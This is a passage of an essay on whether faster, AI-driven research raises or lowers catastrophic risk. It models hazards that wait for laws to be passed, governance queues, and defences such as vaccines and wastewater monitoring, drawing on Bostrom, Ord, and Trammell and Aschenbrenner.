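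It can be unclear whether a danger comes from particular events or builds up with time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a compressed century in which more than one nuclear close call happens each year on average. That rate is right if close calls come from particular crises, because all of those crises still happen. If close calls come from keeping missiles on alert year after year, the compressed century would have only about a tenth as many.

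Bostrom argued that state risks are a reason to speed up if people have a realistic chance of reaching a later period when the remaining risks are much lower. But he thought the present state risk was fairly low, so a decade's delay would add little state risk and might leave people much better prepared for the dangerous steps. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly argues that the total step risk from technologies other than AI is generally far higher than the total state risk.

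In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) puts more weight on the dangers of waiting. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. Each day without the operation adds a small risk, while the operation carries a large risk once. He also describes Binder's simple 2021 model for choosing when to build superintelligence. In this model, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of preparation raises the chance of surviving that step by a larger proportion than the yearly background risk. If that risk is 0.1 per cent and the chance of survival is 90 per cent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance to more than 90.09 per cent.

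### Advancing everything or only some things

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by the research institute Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord asks what would happen if all progress, including social and moral progress, came a year earlier. His answer depends on how humanity ends. If it ends on a fixed date, for instance because of an asteroid, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the higher quality of the final years. If progress itself brings about the end, for instance through a weapon, the end also comes a year earlier, so people lose a year and gain nothing in return. Ord compares this loss to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving.

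Ord concludes that the usual case for progress depends on what will eventually end humanity, which studies of the value of progress rarely discuss. He doesn't conclude that progress is bad. If the final years were ten times as good as the present ones, even an 11 per cent chance of a fixed end date would make advancing progress worthwhile on average.

Ord's thought experiment moves all progress forward once, whereas uneven acceleration makes some kinds of progress faster and leaves others behind. Ord's longer treatment, *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, lists speed-ups separately from advancements. Ord notes that if advancing all progress were bad but advancing some parts were good, advancing only the other parts would be even worse. He suggests that the good parts might be moral and institutional progress, and that it might even make sense to delay technology. AI that speeds up research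 but not lawmaking would do roughly the opposite.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use a formal model in *Existential Risk and Growth* to show how much this matters. They first assume that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. Total risk is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the years people spend there, added up over all levels. If progress is ten times faster, people spend a tenth as long at each level, and the total falls to a tenth. Faster progress helps only if advanced technology eventually brings the yearly risk close enough to zero. Otherwise catastrophe is eventually certain at either speed.

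But the result holds only if everything that affects the risk speeds up together. In their counterexample, technology raises the yearly risk, while the policies and tools that reduce it improve at a fixed pace however fast technology moves. The yearly risk after *t* years is the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)². If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, for instance, the yearly risks add up to 2 over all time, and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the sum grows without limit and the chance of survival is zero.

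Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more optimistic in their main model because people will give up more consumption for safety as they get richer. The yearly risk rises at first and later falls, and acceleration makes it fall sooner. In their simulation, the chance of survival is about 65 per cent, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by 0.7 percentage points. However, the model's ideal planner adjusts policy instantly, so governance latency is zero. They acknowledge that the result could be weaker or reversed if policy is far from ideal.

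### Twenty hazards in a century or a decade

A hazard without rules is also a state risk, because the danger accumulates for as long as the hazard–governance gap lasts. Faster research shortens most states tied to a given level of technology, but it lengthens this one. Whether total risk goes up or down depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose a century of progress produces 20 hazards, one every five years at the old pace. Each hazard carries a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe for every year it is usable without effective rules. All other dangers together add a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which ends once the century's worth of progress is complete.

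At the old pace, lawmakers who begin when the research is half done finish just in time, so there are no gaps and the only risk is the background risk over 100 years. With all research ten times faster, the background risk lasts only ten years, but each of the 20 hazards has a gap of 4.5 years, as in the running example. These gaps add up to 90 hazard-years. If lawmakers can complete only one law every two years, each gap is 1.5 years longer than the one before it. The extra time ranges from zero for the first hazard to 28.5 years for the last and adds 285 hazard-years.

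If the yearly risks add up to *H*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^−*H*. This is lower than *H* because adding the risks also counts catastrophes that would come after the first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, uses the same formula to combine state and step risks.

| | Slow century | Fast decade, no queue | Fast decade with a queue |
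|---|---|---|---|
| Years of background risk | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Hazard-years without rules | 0 | 90 | 375 |
| Sum of yearly risks (*H*) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.385 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 9.5% | 9.5% | 32% |

Without a queue, the fast decade is exactly as dangerous as the slow century. This doesn't depend on the speedup being tenfold, because lawmakers at the old pace always have one law in progress, so each year of background risk that acceleration removes is replaced by one hazard-year without rules. Acceleration therefore raises the total risk if a hazard-year without rules is more dangerous than a year of all the background risks together, and lowers it if it is less dangerous.

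If lawmakers handle hazards in a queue, the fast decade is more than three times as dangerous. Three-quarters of the 375 hazard-years come from the wait before lawmakers start work on a hazard.

### Which inputs change the answer

These inputs are invented. The background risk of 0.1 per cent equals the present yearly risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, which they chose to match a figure from Stern (2007), but nobody has measured the risk from an uncontrolled hazard of unknown kind. The next table changes one input at a time.

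| Change | Slow century | Fast decade, no queue | Fast decade with a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 9.5% | 32% |
| Each hazard-year without rules carries 0.2% risk | 9.5% | 17% | 53% |
| Each hazard-year without rules carries 0.02% risk | 9.5% | 2.8% | 8.1% |
| Background risk is 0.5% a year | 39% | 13% | 35% |
| Background risk is 1 in 870,000 a year | 0.01% | 8.6% | 31% |
| Background risk continues for 90 years after the fast decade | 9.5% | 17% | 38% |
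| Each law takes 3.4 years | 9.5% | 6.6% | 30% |
| Lawmakers can complete one law a year | 9.5% | 9.5% | 18% |

Even with a queue, acceleration lowers the total risk if an uncontrolled hazard carries a risk of less than about 0.024 per cent a year, or if the background risk is above about 0.42 per cent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an upper estimate of 1 in 870,000 for natural extinction risks. If these were the only background risks, there would be little reason to hurry to escape them. The case for speed therefore depends on human-made dangers, such as nuclear war, and on whether another century of technology would end them.

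If the background risk continues, the fast decade doesn't reduce it, and over a full hundred years the faster world is more dangerous even without a queue. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* likewise assumes that the danger ends when the transition is complete. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also tests versions in which the danger continues, including one where a quarter of the total hazard at full speed comes after the transition.

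Bostrom counts ordinary deaths from disease and ageing as part of the harm of waiting, which makes the case for speed much stronger. He starts by assuming that a person has 40 years left to live, which implies a risk of death of roughly 2.5 per cent a year, 25 times the background risk used here. He also assumes that superintelligence could remove most of that risk. This gives people alive today a reason to want faster medicine, but humanity survives ordinary deaths, so they don't belong in a calculation of the risk of catastrophe.

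The last two rows compare latency with capacity. Cutting the time for each law from 5 years to 3.4 removes 1.6 years from each of 20 gaps, or 32 hazard-years in total. Doubling the number of laws that lawmakers can complete removes 190 hazard-years. When hazards arrive one at a time, a legislature should mainly try to finish each law faster, but when hazards queue, it gains much more by working on several laws at once. AI that speeds up analysis might help with both, if the same advisers could then serve more committees.

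The calculation also treats all hazards as equally dangerous and independent, and assumes that rules remove their risk completely. In reality, one uncontrolled hazard could make another worse, and some rules would fail. The calculation also leaves out step risk, a fixed risk that each new technology might carry on arrival. Including it would add the same amount to *H* at either speed, so it would not affect which speed is safer.

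### Defences that close a gap without a law

AI would also speed up work on vaccines, detection and protective equipment, so it is perhaps too pessimistic to count every year without rules as equally dangerous. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects on these grounds to Bostrom's proposal of global surveillance. Strict surveillance of laboratories might prevent bioterrorism, but so might vaccines that are cheap and effective enough, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems. On this view, no technology need be too dangerous in every context, but technologies can arrive in a dangerous order. Bostrom himself expects that superintelligence could help to counter new bioweapons.

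Suppose that a defence ends the danger from each hazard two years after the hazard becomes usable, and that separate teams can work on all the defences at once. The 20 gaps then add up to 40 hazard-years, and the total risk in the fast decade is about 5 per cent, roughly half that of the slow century. Even defences against only half of the hazards would greatly reduce the risk, because lawmakers would have fewer to deal with. If every second hazard still needs a law, the extra waiting falls from 285 hazard-years to 45, and the total risk falls from 32 to about 11 per cent.

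Two years is optimistic for a vaccine but not absurd, since the first Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year, most of it in trials. If the pathogen isn't spreading, researchers running a trial can measure antibodies but can't count how many infections the vaccine prevents.

Factories also have to make the doses. AI may improve the process, but people still have to build or convert the plants, obtain the materials and check each batch.

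Finally, people have to use the defence. If two pathogens a year each need a vaccine, and each vaccine takes two years to develop, make and distribute, then by Little's law four vaccination programmes have to run at once. Over the decade, health services would have to offer 20 new vaccines, and many people might refuse some of them. Even air filters take time, because somebody has to install them in millions of buildings and maintain them.

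Defences therefore have their own latency and capacity, and a defence designed for a particular pathogen can't be finished until scientists know what the pathogen is. General defences partly avoid this problem because people can put them in place before any particular hazard appears. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater to detect pandemics early, which reduces the risk from biological experiments by the same proportion however many are under way. Safety equipment, by contrast, has to be installed in each laboratory.

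If monitoring halved the yearly risk from every uncontrolled hazard, the total risk with a queue would fall from 32 to about 18 per cent. That is still nearly twice the risk of the slow century, but the reduction would apply to the twentieth hazard as soon as it became usable, 33 years before its rules were in place. Detection reduces harm only if people act on the warning, for example by isolating the sick or handing out stockpiled masks. Governments can often pay for such preparations from an ordinary health budget, without a separate law for each hazard.
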